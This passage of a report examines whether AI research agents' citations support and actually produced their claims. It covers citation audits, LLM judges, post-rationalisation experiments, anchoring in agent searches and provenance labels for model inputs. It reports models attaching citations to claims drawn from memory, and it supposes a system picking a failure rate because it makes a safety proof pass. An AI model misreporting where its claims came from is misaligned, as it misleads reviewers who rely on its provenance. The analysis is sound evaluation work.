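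The last column probably overstates the problem. A citation failed if the source contradicted the facts, did not mention them or left the judge unsure. When a link came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues treated it as a citation for every uncited sentence before it, although the model may have meant it for only the last one. They also cut each source to 5,000 characters for the relevance check. If they did the same for the fact check, a statistic on page 60 of a handbook would have counted as missing.

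More searching lowered the support rate. Onweller and colleagues limited two of the models to between 2 and 150 tool calls (searches and similar actions). GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% at 2 calls to 46% at 10 and 17% at 150, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers think the models lose track of which information came from which source as material accumulates. The scoring could also contribute to the drop, if reports based on more searches have more uncited sentences before each link.

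*OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests agents on unsolved biomedical questions, includes an audit of 4,649 citations by three models, all with identifiers that lead to real records. A language model judged that 37.4% of the cited papers supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. The audit found no detectable relation between citations that did not support the claim and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded, so readers can't assume that a careful-looking answer has sound citations. SourceCheckup, an earlier test of medical answers described in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, also found that valid links did not guarantee full support, even when models used retrieval.

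### Language models as judges

All of these audits use a language model to decide whether a source supports a claim, because people would take too long. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 such decisions. They had two people repeat 100 of them and found a correlation of 0.62 between the model's answers and the two people's, which the researchers call moderate. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the model they used as a judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

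Hirsch and colleagues tested their judge on 50 sentences, each of which two graduate students had labelled independently, with a third settling disagreements. The judge chose the same label as the people 76% of the time. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.62 between the judge's labels and the people's final labels, and 0.71 between the two students' labels. People also disagree about what counts as support, so no judge could reach 1 on this task.

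The judge's errors can bias the reported rate of unsupported citations even when it errs equally often in both directions. If a share *u* of citations is unsupported, and the judge mislabels 15% of supported citations and 15% of unsupported ones, it will report a rate of 0.85*u* + 0.15(1 − *u*). A true rate of 17% would be reported as about 27%, while a true rate of 50% would still be reported as 50%. Such a judge makes good systems look worse than they are and shrinks the measured difference between good and bad ones.

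The choice of judge also changes the result. In OpenBioRQ, a GLM model judged that 15.9% of citations pointed to the wrong paper, while Claude Opus judged that 10.6% of the same citations did. The GLM judge marked more of the citations by Qwen and DeepSeek as wrong than Opus did, but fewer of those by GLM-5.1 (56.7%, against 64.9% for Opus). It may be biased towards its own family of models, though GLM-5.1 supplied only 97 of the citations.

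Estimates for the same product can differ even more between sources. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a citation accuracy of 81% for Gemini's research agent and 90% for Perplexity's, while DeepTRACE reports 50% and 58%. Different questions and product versions may account for part of this gap. An exact percentage from any one audit therefore doesn't deserve much weight, but across the audits, links work far more often than they support the text.

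### How often people misquote sources

Human authors misreport sources too. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 "quotations", meaning claims credited to a source. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong, with major errors in 8.0% of all quotations and minor errors in 7.8%. One major error was a claim about Korsakoff's syndrome that cited sources which never mention it. One minor error was writing "42 patients" when there were 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s. In the seven studies that measured agreement between checkers, the average kappa was 0.73.

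Error rates vary so much between studies that Baethge and Jergas would expect a new study to find anything from 5% to 46%. The rate also depends on the denominator. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, estimates that 14.5% of cited claims are inaccurate. Dividing the errors by the number of references instead gives 24.1%, which is higher because one reference often backs several claims.

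Agents may be closer to people on serious errors than the audits first suggest. The nearest equivalent to a major error in *OpenBioRQ* is a wrong-paper citation, and the rate of these was 10.6% to 15.9%, compared with 8.0% for major errors by people. For DeepSeek-V4 alone, the two judges gave rates of 7.6% and 13.1%. Agents do much worse on partial support, which accounted for 46.7% of their citations, compared with 7.8% for minor errors by people. These comparisons are imperfect because unsolved research questions are hard to source and the human studies used people as judges.

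Agents can also produce far more citations. The biomedical papers in the Lancet audit had about 39 references each. Baethge and Jergas found an average of 1.56 quotations per reference, which would mean about 61 cited claims per paper. About ten of those would be wrong, about half of them seriously. Sharma and colleagues report 111 citations at 81% accuracy for Gemini's agent, or about 21 inaccurate citations, and 31 at 90% for Perplexity's, or about three. If those accuracy figures are right, a report from an agent that cites sparingly might contain fewer citation errors than a journal article.

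Human authors often haven't read the work they cite. Baethge and Jergas found that 5.3% of quotations were secondary, meaning that the cited work had itself taken the claim from somewhere else. Many researchers in the GhostCite survey also admitted to copying references without checking them. A log can show that an agent opened the cited page, which is better evidence than an author's word. But it doesn't prove that the claim came from that page, because the model that wrote the sentence may have seen only notes on a summary of it.

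Human review of the finished report doesn't always catch the errors either. In June, Hale (2026) reported in the TechRadar article *A major KPMG report on AI* that a report from the consulting firm was full of AI hallucinations. GPTZero, which scanned the NeurIPS papers, was warning of a rise in hallucinated citations. A research agent could easily retrieve such a report and treat it as reliable because of the publisher's name.

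### Links in a provenance field

A working link in a provenance field shows only that a page exists. Suppose a research agent supplies links for the 120 sourced assumptions in the gas plant model. At the human rate of major errors, about 10 of the sources would fail to support their values. At the rates Onweller and colleagues measured, the number would be about 28 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 63 for GPT-5.4. These estimates are rough because the audits scored sentences in reports, not parameters in models. Hirsch and colleagues also excluded tables from their analysis, and failure rates are usually in tables.

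A page can state the right number and still be the wrong source for the model. After existence and support, *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds a third question, whether the source suits the intended use. A page might give 0.02 a year for valves in clean water when the gas plant needs a figure for valves in gas service. It might also count only complete failures to close when the model needs to include slow closure and leaks as well.

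Someone therefore has to open each page, find the row and compare the type of valve, the conditions, the units and the definition of failure. The students who labelled sentences for Hirsch and colleagues took about ten minutes per sentence. At that speed, one person would need 20 hours to check 120 sources, which is practical for a gas plant.

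## Citations that support a claim but did not produce it

A person could check in twenty hours of reading whether 120 sources support the values in the gas plant model. That would tell them whether each citation is correct, in the terms of Wallat and colleagues. They still could not tell whether the AI system took the values from those sources, and so whether the citations are faithful or post-rationalised.

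Some systems post-rationalise by design, writing the whole answer before searching for documents to attach. The harder case is a system that has the documents while it writes. Wallat and colleagues give two conditions for a faithful citation, both of which an outsider can test. Adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change the citation. Changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change the answer, unless the model uses other evidence or its memory.

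### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested the first condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave the model real user questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it into a different passage and asked again. If the model now cited that passage for the phrase, they counted the citation as post-rationalised.

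The model cited a passage from outside the retrieved set in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages that it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for something else. The 57% is the share of planted passages that the model cited in a test designed to provoke post-rationalised citations. Wallat and colleagues summarise it as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

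The experiment also had no control, so the model might have cited some of those passages even without the planted phrase. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and subtracted the rate at which it cited the same passages with nothing planted.

In one of their cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

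For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero, so planting caused all of the citations. With planting, the rate was 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, although the lowest of the three is closer to one in eleven.

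For passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, the rate of citation for the planted claim was 11% to 20%. Counting a citation anywhere in the answer gave rates of 79% to 90%, but these are not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. The control rate by that count was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the model already cited.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another way to read these results. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, and the passage does contain the claim's words once they have been planted there, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction crudely. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how often this reading fits. The citation is poor either way, since four words at the end of a plot summary are no evidence about a film's cast.

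In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) offer an explanation of why so few words can move a citation. They studied activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answered questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a passage that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant passage. The researchers copied activations from one run into the other to see which switched the citation on or off.

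The activations at the word "Uganda" in the question were influential, although the question was identical in both runs. The network had apparently marked the name there as one that also appeared in the passage. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with answering and rely heavily on matching names. They studied one small model and very simple questions, but this mechanism would explain the Heath Ledger case.

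### Training by reward for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether newer training methods make citations more faithful. Developers train some search agents with a program that rewards final answers that match a reference answer. The researchers tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all built from the same Qwen model, which let them compare each agent with the original model.

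None of the three models had a detectably lower rate of post-rationalisation than the original model. The rates for Search-R1 and ReSearch were within about four percentage points of the original's, some higher and some lower. R-Search had slightly higher rates on all four sets of questions, and the difference was statistically significant on the web pages (5.9% against 2.9%). The samples were large enough to reveal a change of about seven points, so a smaller improvement could have gone unnoticed.

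This is to be expected, because an agent that finds the right answer loses no reward for citing the wrong passage. But the researchers gave every agent the same five passages, whereas the developers had trained the agents to run their own searches. Citations might be more faithful when an agent chooses its own sources.

### Replacing a value in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the second condition with a method they call counterfactual value substitution. This is how it worked for one question, about who played Snowman in the film *Smokey and the Bandit*:

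1. The model answers from five retrieved passages. A program finds a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, in this case the film's year, 1977.
2. The program replaces 1977 with 1952 throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. The model answers the same question again. If it gives 1952, it took the year from the passages. If it gives 1977, the year came from parametric memory, because 1977 no longer appears in anything the model can read.
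4. If the answer contains neither year, or both, the researchers normally discard the case.

Qwen2.5-7B wrote 1977 and cited three of the edited passages. When the researchers changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, it answered that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967. That answer is absurd, but its citation correctly identifies the date's source.

The researchers asked each of six small open models 800 questions. The number after each Qwen model's name, like the 8B in Llama's, is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters.

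| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims that carried a citation | Passage-based claims that carried a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. A citation is therefore almost no evidence that the model used a source. The two smallest models often left out citations.

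Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more often, perhaps because they have memorized more. Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so size is only part of the explanation.

The rates also depend on how far the program moves the value. A model is more likely to accept a slightly wrong date than one that is far off. With dates two to five years off, 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims and 8.5% of Qwen2.5-14B's came from memory. These shares were 8.2% and 13.3% at the default distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% and 17.6% at 120 to 200 years.

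For this reason, Abbas and colleagues say the test is better described as measuring "resistance to contradicting evidence". In one of their examples, the program treated numbers below 1600 as ordinary quantities and scaled them, which moved the founding of the medieval Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037, which counted as a claim from memory, but a model could have read the passages carefully and still rejected 1866. The rates for small changes are probably the best estimates of how often these models ignored their sources, but the researchers measured them for only two models.

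Small details of the procedure also affect the results. In an earlier version, the program edited the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then have 2029 in its text, and a model that read 2016 in the title would seem to have answered from memory. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

### What the annotators disputed

Three graduate students judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority verdict matched the label in 82.8% of cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the label said the claim came from the passages, but the students thought it came from the model's memory.

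In 15 of those 18 cases, the model repeated the false value and objected to it. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, with citations, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. The program's judgment and the students' were both reasonable. The year 2029 came from the passages, but the model could hardly have objected to it without comparing it with something learned in training.

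Such objections occurred in about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's records, under 1% of Llama's and only one of Qwen2.5-7B's. Abbas and colleagues count them as claims from the passages. Excluding them would raise Qwen2.5-14B's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. In a provenance record, such an objection would be more useful than 1977 or 1952 alone, because it shows both the source's value and that the value may be wrong.

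### Why support checks cannot detect origin

Developers usually check citations with a program that estimates whether a passage supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support could identify claims that models wrote from memory rather than from the passages. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Four support checkers, each applied to all six models, averaged 0.53.

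Abbas and colleagues argue that no support check could tell whether a citation produced a claim, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. Their argument holds in ordinary use, since even a perfect support check would return the same verdict for a faithful citation and a post-rationalised one.

But the argument doesn't explain this experiment's result, since the researchers had removed the true value from every passage. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained the claimed number, but 96.5% of the cited claims from passages did. A text search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checker instead gave the memory claims higher support on average, 0.33 against 0.21. It seems to have responded to the shared topic and missed the wrong number, which is a serious weakness in a tool for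 checking numerical assumptions.

### Why the best detector was too weak to use

The most successful methods, which averaged an AUROC of 0.79, measured how much the model's probabilities for the disputed number changed when the passages were removed. If the model assigns 1977 about the same probability without the passages as with them, it had probably memorized the year.

That sounds useful, but most claims come from the passages, so many of the flags are false alarms. Let *p* be the share of flagged claims that really came from memory, and let missing such a claim be *c* times as costly as a false alarm. The average gain from a flag is then

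*pc* − (1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If the two errors are equally costly, *p* must exceed 50%, and the highest value on any of the six models was 45%.

A safety engineer might reasonably consider a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 25%. With that weighting, flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B and by 7% or less for the other five models. The detector might help with some models, but someone would first have to run the substitution test to find out which.

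The scores also apply only when the number in doubt is already identified. When the detector had to search the whole answer of Qwen2.5-7B for suspicious numbers, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. It also needs the model's probabilities for each word, which the developers of closed frontier models do not release in the required form.

Abbas and colleagues think the main obstacle is that the detector measures what a model can produce from memory instead of what it used to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

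### Retrieved, cited and influential documents

A provenance record could try to describe influence directly. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) propose keeping three lists for each answer: the documents the system retrieved, the ones it cited and the ones that influenced the answer. To measure influence, their program removes one document at a time, has the model answer again, and scores how much the wording and citations change. The score runs from 0 to 1, and wording counts for 80% of it. Each document then gets one of four labels.

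| | High influence | Low influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

"Hallucinated citation" is a confusing name here, because the document is real and may support the answer. "Post-rationalised" would be closer.

In their worked example, the question is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model retrieved ten documents, correctly answered that both were American, and cited exactly the two documents it should have. But by the influence test, only one of those two influenced the answer, along with seven documents the model had not cited.

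The example is weaker evidence than it looks. The average influence score was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so even the lowest of the ten must have been at least 0.65. Removing any document, even the one cited document that the program labelled as having little influence, changed most of the answer's wording or citations. The program sets its threshold at the median score or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher, so it usually labels about half the documents as influential. Much of the measured influence may be a small model's tendency to reword its answer after any change to the input. A control like Khan and Bhuyan's would help separate that from real influence.

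Faizan and Alharthi ran the rest of their system on 7,405 questions but switched off the influence test, because it would have taken about eleven runs per question. The cited titles scored 71.6% for agreement with the correct ones, but only 53.5% of the answers were right. These figures show that a system can cite good sources and still answer wrongly, but they don't measure whether the cited sources influenced the answers. The three lists are still a sensible way to organise a record, though a system can keep only the first two reliably, and the third is currently an experimental estimate.

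### Frontier systems and mathematical models

All of these tests used short factual questions. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, except for Command R+, which dates from 2024. No test covered a current frontier model or an AI system building a mathematical model. If reliance on memory keeps rising with model size, frontier models could post-rationalise more often, but they might also detect and report more conflicts, as Qwen2.5-14B did.

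*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) comes close to testing which source a claim came from, using a newer model, GPT-5.4. The researchers had the model search the web, then found 113 pairs of retrieved pages that appeared to support the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, kept everything else the same, and had the model write its answer again. The version with headings and lists received about half a citation more per answer. It was not clear whether the format affected the model's chance of citing the page at all.

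The experiment measures which source is cited, and a source can be cited without having influenced the answer. It still suggests a problem for provenance records. If two handbooks both give the value 0.02, how often each is cited may depend partly on which has the neater layout.

Other evidence about frontier models is less direct. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), an entry in a contest on answering scientific questions, reports that GPT-5.5 scored only 0.417 for citation faithfulness, which measures whether the cited documents support the claims. The paper infers that frontier models answered mostly from what they had learned in training, but a model that used the documents and then cited them carelessly would also score badly.

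A model's answer can also stay the same for reasons other than ignoring the citation. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, gave open models excerpts from American court decisions and asked them to choose the legal rule that a cited case had established. Replacing the case's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed the choice at most 21.7% of the time. The models may have ignored the citation, or the surrounding text may have been enough to identify the rule.

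An AI system that builds a model of a gas plant can get a number from sources other than memory and retrieved pages. It might copy 0.02 from an earlier draft or an engineer's suggestion, or choose it because a higher value would make the safety proof fail. The published tests have no category for a number chosen for its effect on the proof, which is probably the origin an auditor would most want to know about. Value substitution could still be adapted by changing the figure in the handbook extract and checking whether the plant model's figure changes too.

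### Does origin matter if the source supports the value?

One might object that none of this matters once an engineer has found 0.02 in the handbook for the right valve and conditions. People often remember a fact first and look up a reference later. In Abbas and colleagues' test, the models that relied on memory usually gave the true value, while those that followed their sources repeated a false one.

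The objection is right about what the handbook says, but a citation also suggests that the evidence as a whole favours the value, and whether that suggestion is justified depends on how the system chose the source. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that any one source has a 0.6 probability of agreeing with 0.02 if the value is right and a 0.2 probability if it is wrong. If an engineer picks one source in advance and it agrees, the odds in favour of 0.02 triple (0.6/0.2 = 3).

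Now suppose that an AI system starts from the value 0.02 and looks through ten independent sources for one that agrees. If the value is right, the probability of finding at least one is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or nearly 1. If the value is wrong, the probability is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Finding a source that agrees therefore multiplies the odds that the value is right by only about 1.12. A reader who began with even odds should be 75% confident in the value after the engineer's check and 53% confident after the system's search, yet the provenance field contains the same reference in both cases.

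A reader could correct for this by seeing the other nine sources, without knowing what happened inside the network, which is a reason to log what the system retrieved. Current checks mostly compare one claim with one passage. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) leaves to future work the question of whether all the cited evidence together justifies a claim, allowing for contradictions and selective citation.

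A log of retrieved sources will not help if the system never found the contrary ones. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes bias in how models interpret evidence from bias in which evidence they choose to test. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) measured how a wrong suggestion affects an agent's searches. They built small collections of invented documents, some supporting a right answer and some a wrong one. In one condition, the user added a guess to the question: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

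When the guess was wrong, the share of searches that found a document contradicting it fell by 55.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 41 points for its GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy fell by more than 40 points for each model. Luna tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, which may explain part of the drop, because a keyword search for a name returns documents that mention it. A search for "shutdown valve failure rate 0.02" could similarly favor documents that mention that figure.

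The wrong guess had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, so not all search agents have this fault. Four other models lost between 15 and 34 points of accuracy, mostly because they did not open the contrary documents or gave the wrong answer after reading them. The documents were only a sentence or two long, and real engineering sources are harder to find and interpret.

Telling the agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis helped several of them, including both GPT-5.6 models. But MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary documents more often and became 10.5 points less accurate. An engineer can take a simpler precaution by asking for published failure rates for the valve without mentioning 0.02.

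## Life cycle and simulation models whose inputs need sources

Analysts who estimate the environmental footprint of products build models from hundreds or thousands of sourced numbers, and some now use language models to find them. Their method, life cycle assessment, adds up a product's emissions and other effects from raw materials to disposal. The results depend heavily on the inputs. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) note in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* that estimates for bioenergy range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, depending on what the analyst counts as part of the system and assumes about soil. A negative estimate means the fuel removes more greenhouse gas than it emits. Several standards in the field require independent review, and reviewers rely on citations to check the facts and choices behind a result.

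### Emission factors

The basic input is the emission factor, the amount of greenhouse gas released per unit of an activity, such as growing a kilogram of cotton. An analyst matches each item a company buys to a factor, multiplies the amount bought by that factor, and adds up the results.

Two good emission factors for the same item can give very different answers. Balaji, Ebrahimi and colleagues give two for pears in *Emission Factor Recommendation for Life Cycle Assessments with Generative AI*. The database ecoinvent lists 0.31 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilogram of pears grown in China, which covers farming, harvesting and distribution. A model from the US Environmental Protection Agency divides the emissions of the whole fruit and nut sector by its output in dollars, which gives 0.5 kg per dollar. A $2 pear weighing 200 grams accounts for 0.06 kg by the first factor and 1 kg,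 about 16 times as much, by the second.

A reviewer therefore needs to know the database, its version, the exact entry and the method. The wording of an entry matters because, in ecoinvent, "market for melon" includes transport to the market and "melon production" does not.

### A test with practising analysts

Donaldson and colleagues gave 22 life cycle assessment tasks to 11 general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models had no access to search or documents, so they answered from what they had learned in training. Seventeen practitioners wrote 168 reviews of the answers without knowing which model had produced each answer. The researchers asked for reviewers with at least five years' experience but relied on self-reported experience.

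The practitioners judged that 37% of the responses contained inaccurate or misleading information. The share ranged from 25% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1. A single error was enough to fail a response, and feedback from a trial round showed that reviewers might mark an accurate answer as misleading because of its explanation or layout. This may have raised DeepSeek-R1's share, because the survey showed its intermediate reasoning and its answer as one text. Elsewhere, Donaldson and colleagues put the share of answers with factual errors at around one in five, so 37% probably overstates the rate of false statements.

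Some of the tasks asked for citations. Reviewers drew a box around each citation and gave it one of four labels:

- correct and relevant;
- the document does not exist;
- the document exists but is not relevant;
- the document exists but the reviewer could not access it.

The fourth label describes a citation that has passed an existence check but has not yet had a support check. It is useful in a field where much of the data requires a licence. A provenance record could store the results of the two checks separately so that nobody confuses them.

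Some models produced hallucinated citations at rates of up to 40%, which should be read as the share of citations that were wrong. The printed formula mistakenly divides the number of correct citations in each response by the number of all citations, then averages over the responses. Under that formula, a model with only correct citations would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The results make sense only if the formula is reversed, because Donaldson and colleagues put the rate below about 10% for the models with no citations marked as hallucinated, and their chart plots inaccurate citations.

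The text is less clear about which citations count as wrong. "Inaccurate" could include real documents that are irrelevant, in which case the 40% mixes fabricated and misattributed citations. The text also refers to dividing by "verifiable" citations, which suggests that the researchers left out the ones nobody could access. If two of a response's ten citations are fabricated and four are inaccessible, its rate is 20% with the inaccessible ones in the denominator and 33% without them.

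The citation figures also rest on very few reviews. The 168 reviews average about 15 per model, and only some of those covered tasks with citations. Reviewers marked no citation as hallucinated for the Claude, Mistral, Amazon Nova and OpenAI models. Donaldson and colleagues say that this doesn't prove these models never hallucinate, and that finding a rate of 10% would take at least ten citations. Ten is too few to be confident, because a model that fabricates a tenth of its citations would still produce ten good ones in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). It takes 29 good ones to bring that chance below 5%. The benchmark shows that older models without search fabricated sources in this field too, as they did in the larger tests of prompted citations, but its sample is too small to rank the models.

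### Factors chosen from a database

Balaji and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, built a system called Parakeet in which the language model selects a factor instead of writing one. The model first turns a purchasing entry such as "FAC.WRC.OAL0508IN9.GRU" into plain words, in this case a combination wrench. A second program compares that description with those in a database and retrieves up to ten similar factors. The language model then picks one and explains the choice. With a database of detailed production processes, the model can also return no match.

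This design nearly rules out fabricated factors, because every candidate is a real database entry. Across six datasets with about 11,000 items, the model's first choice was right for 86.9% of items on average. It did best with broad industry categories and worst with food ingredients, where it was right for 71.0% of 1,956 items.

In about 93% of its 567 errors with food, the model chose a factor when the correct answer was "no match". For wine, for example, it chose the factor for grapes. Only 354 of the ingredients had a suitable factor in the database, and for those the model was right 98.1% of the time. These figures imply that when the database had no suitable factor, the model picked an unsuitable one about a third of the time, despite instructions not to.

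The provenance field for the wine would then name a real entry with a real number, but the number would leave out everything between the vineyard and the bottle. Checking that the entry exists wouldn't catch the error. Retrieval from a curated database replaces fabricated citations with misattributed ones, which occur less often. An AI system that chooses from a handbook of failure rates could make the same mistake by taking the closest valve in the table when the right one isn't there.

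People also find this work hard. One of the researchers, who was new to the field, took about four hours to match 55 items by hand, then rechecked some of them and disagreed with 40% of the earlier choices. Balaji and colleagues recommend human review for important items and report that six people using Parakeet can get through 2,000 a day. In an eight-hour day, that gives each person less than a minute and a half per item. The reviewers who set the correct answers saw only the factors that Parakeet had shortlisted, so they could have missed a better one elsewhere in the database.

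*Emission-GPT* (2025), a system for compiling air pollution inventories, relies more on the standing of its sources. It recommends vehicle exhaust factors from authoritative standards and guidelines "without further evaluation". An official source is a good reason to trust a factor, but the factor is still wrong if it is applied to a different type of engine.

### Reviewing a sample instead of every line

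A large company may buy more than 10,000 different materials, and an expert needs at least ten minutes to match each one, so a single footprint takes about 1,700 hours of work. In *Criteria for Credible AI-assisted Carbon Footprinting Systems*, Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that auditors should review the AI system as a whole rather than every line it produces. The auditors would compare its choices with experts' choices on a test set, check that it gives similar answers for similar materials, and examine a sample of its output. The system should also warn users about poor matches, and its audit trail could cover example data instead of each product.

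Ulissi and colleagues work for Watershed, which makes such systems and would benefit from cheaper reviews. Their argument is still reasonable for a carbon footprint, where the total is the sum of thousands of small items and an error in any one changes it little. They would still have auditors review the most important results, and they would not accept a correct total alone, because a system can reach it for the wrong reasons.

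A safety proof is less tolerant of error, because a single wrong failure rate can make it worthless. If 2 of the 200 assumptions in the gas plant model have bad sources, a reviewer who checks 20 at random will miss both about 81% of the time. The sample gives a fair idea of the system's general reliability, but little information about the shutdown valve. Sampling is also unnecessary here, since a person can read the sources for all 200 assumptions in a few days.

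### Letting the language model write only prose

Another design has the language model write the report but forbids it to produce, alter or round any result. Golden, Indelicato and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI orchestration of heterogeneous economic models for rapid, multi-scenario analysis*, used this design to connect 16 existing models of oil, gas, shipping, water, fertiliser and the wider economy, and applied the system to the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz. For each figure, the system stores a chain that leads from the report back to the output of an economic model, then to that model's input, the parameter behind the input, and the narrative from which the parameter came.

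The chain helps analysts find mistakes. In the mildest scenario, one model calculated that world output would fall by 15.7%, at least ten times the fall in any other model. The system flagged the figure and kept it on record, and a later run gave 0.157%. The first figure is exactly 100 times the second, so someone or something probably confused fractions with percentages. The chain also helps analysts see when agreement between models isn't independent evidence. Four models showed the same 58.3% rise in the oil price, but only because the system had passed the price from one level of models to the next.

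However, the language model also writes the narrative at the end of the chain. It composes a narrative for each scenario from a description of the crisis, then extracts numbers from it, such as how long the closure lasts and how much production stops, to use as inputs to the economic models. Analysts have to approve both the narrative and the numbers. Golden and colleagues acknowledge that the extraction could still be systematically biased, and they have not measured whether it is.

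When an earlier model has calculated an input, the system uses that value and records what it replaced. In the scenario where Gulf desalination plants are destroyed, the economic models were supposed to receive the water shortage from a water model, but no water model ran. The system instead used the figure that the language model had extracted from the narrative.

The rule that the language model may not invent results does not stop it from inventing assumptions. For the gas plant, such a system might write that the shutdown valve "fails about once in fifty years", extract a rate of 0.02 per year from its own sentence, and pass that number to a risk model. Every link from the final risk back to that sentence would be correct, but none would lead to a handbook.

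The weekly updates that Golden and colleagues ran as the crisis went on offer a partial remedy. Each began with a news summary that could contain only figures from a particular article or official data series, so a person can trace those figures to a source outside the system and read it. Most of the economic models also ran as simplified versions with parameters from published literature, and those parameters need their own sources.

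Tsironis, Medrano-García and Guillén-Gosálbez (2026), in *LCAi*, apply a similar rule to statements instead of numbers. Their system helps analysts interpret a finished life cycle assessment, such as one of Italian apples in which diesel was the main problem. It searches research abstracts, company profiles, EU project descriptions and social media posts. The language model must either attach a source identifier to every claim or report insufficient evidence.

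The model also grades its own evidence, and it gave a grade of strong for seven of the eight questions in the apple study. Tsironis and colleagues call these grades diagnostic signals, not measures of performance. That is wise, because models did badly when other researchers asked them to judge references.

### Labels for measured and assumed inputs

Many inputs have no published source, and a modeller can reasonably assume a value as long as readers know it is assumed. *VISA* (He, 2026) is a protocol for describing agent-based models, which simulate many individual actors, such as shoppers or patients. It describes a model in eight tables, one of which lists every input with its value, its data source and one of four labels for how the modeller obtained the value. The last column here shows how the labels apply to the valve.

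| Label | Meaning | How the valve's 0.02 could earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Copied unchanged from the named data | The handbook gives 0.02 for this valve |
| Estimated | Inferred statistically from the named data | An engineer counts failures in the plant's maintenance records |
| Computed | Calculated from other known quantities | An engineer converts 2.3 failures per million hours to a yearly probability |
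| Assumed | Set by design, judgement, convention or the literature, and not taken from the named data | An engineer picks 0.02 as a typical value |

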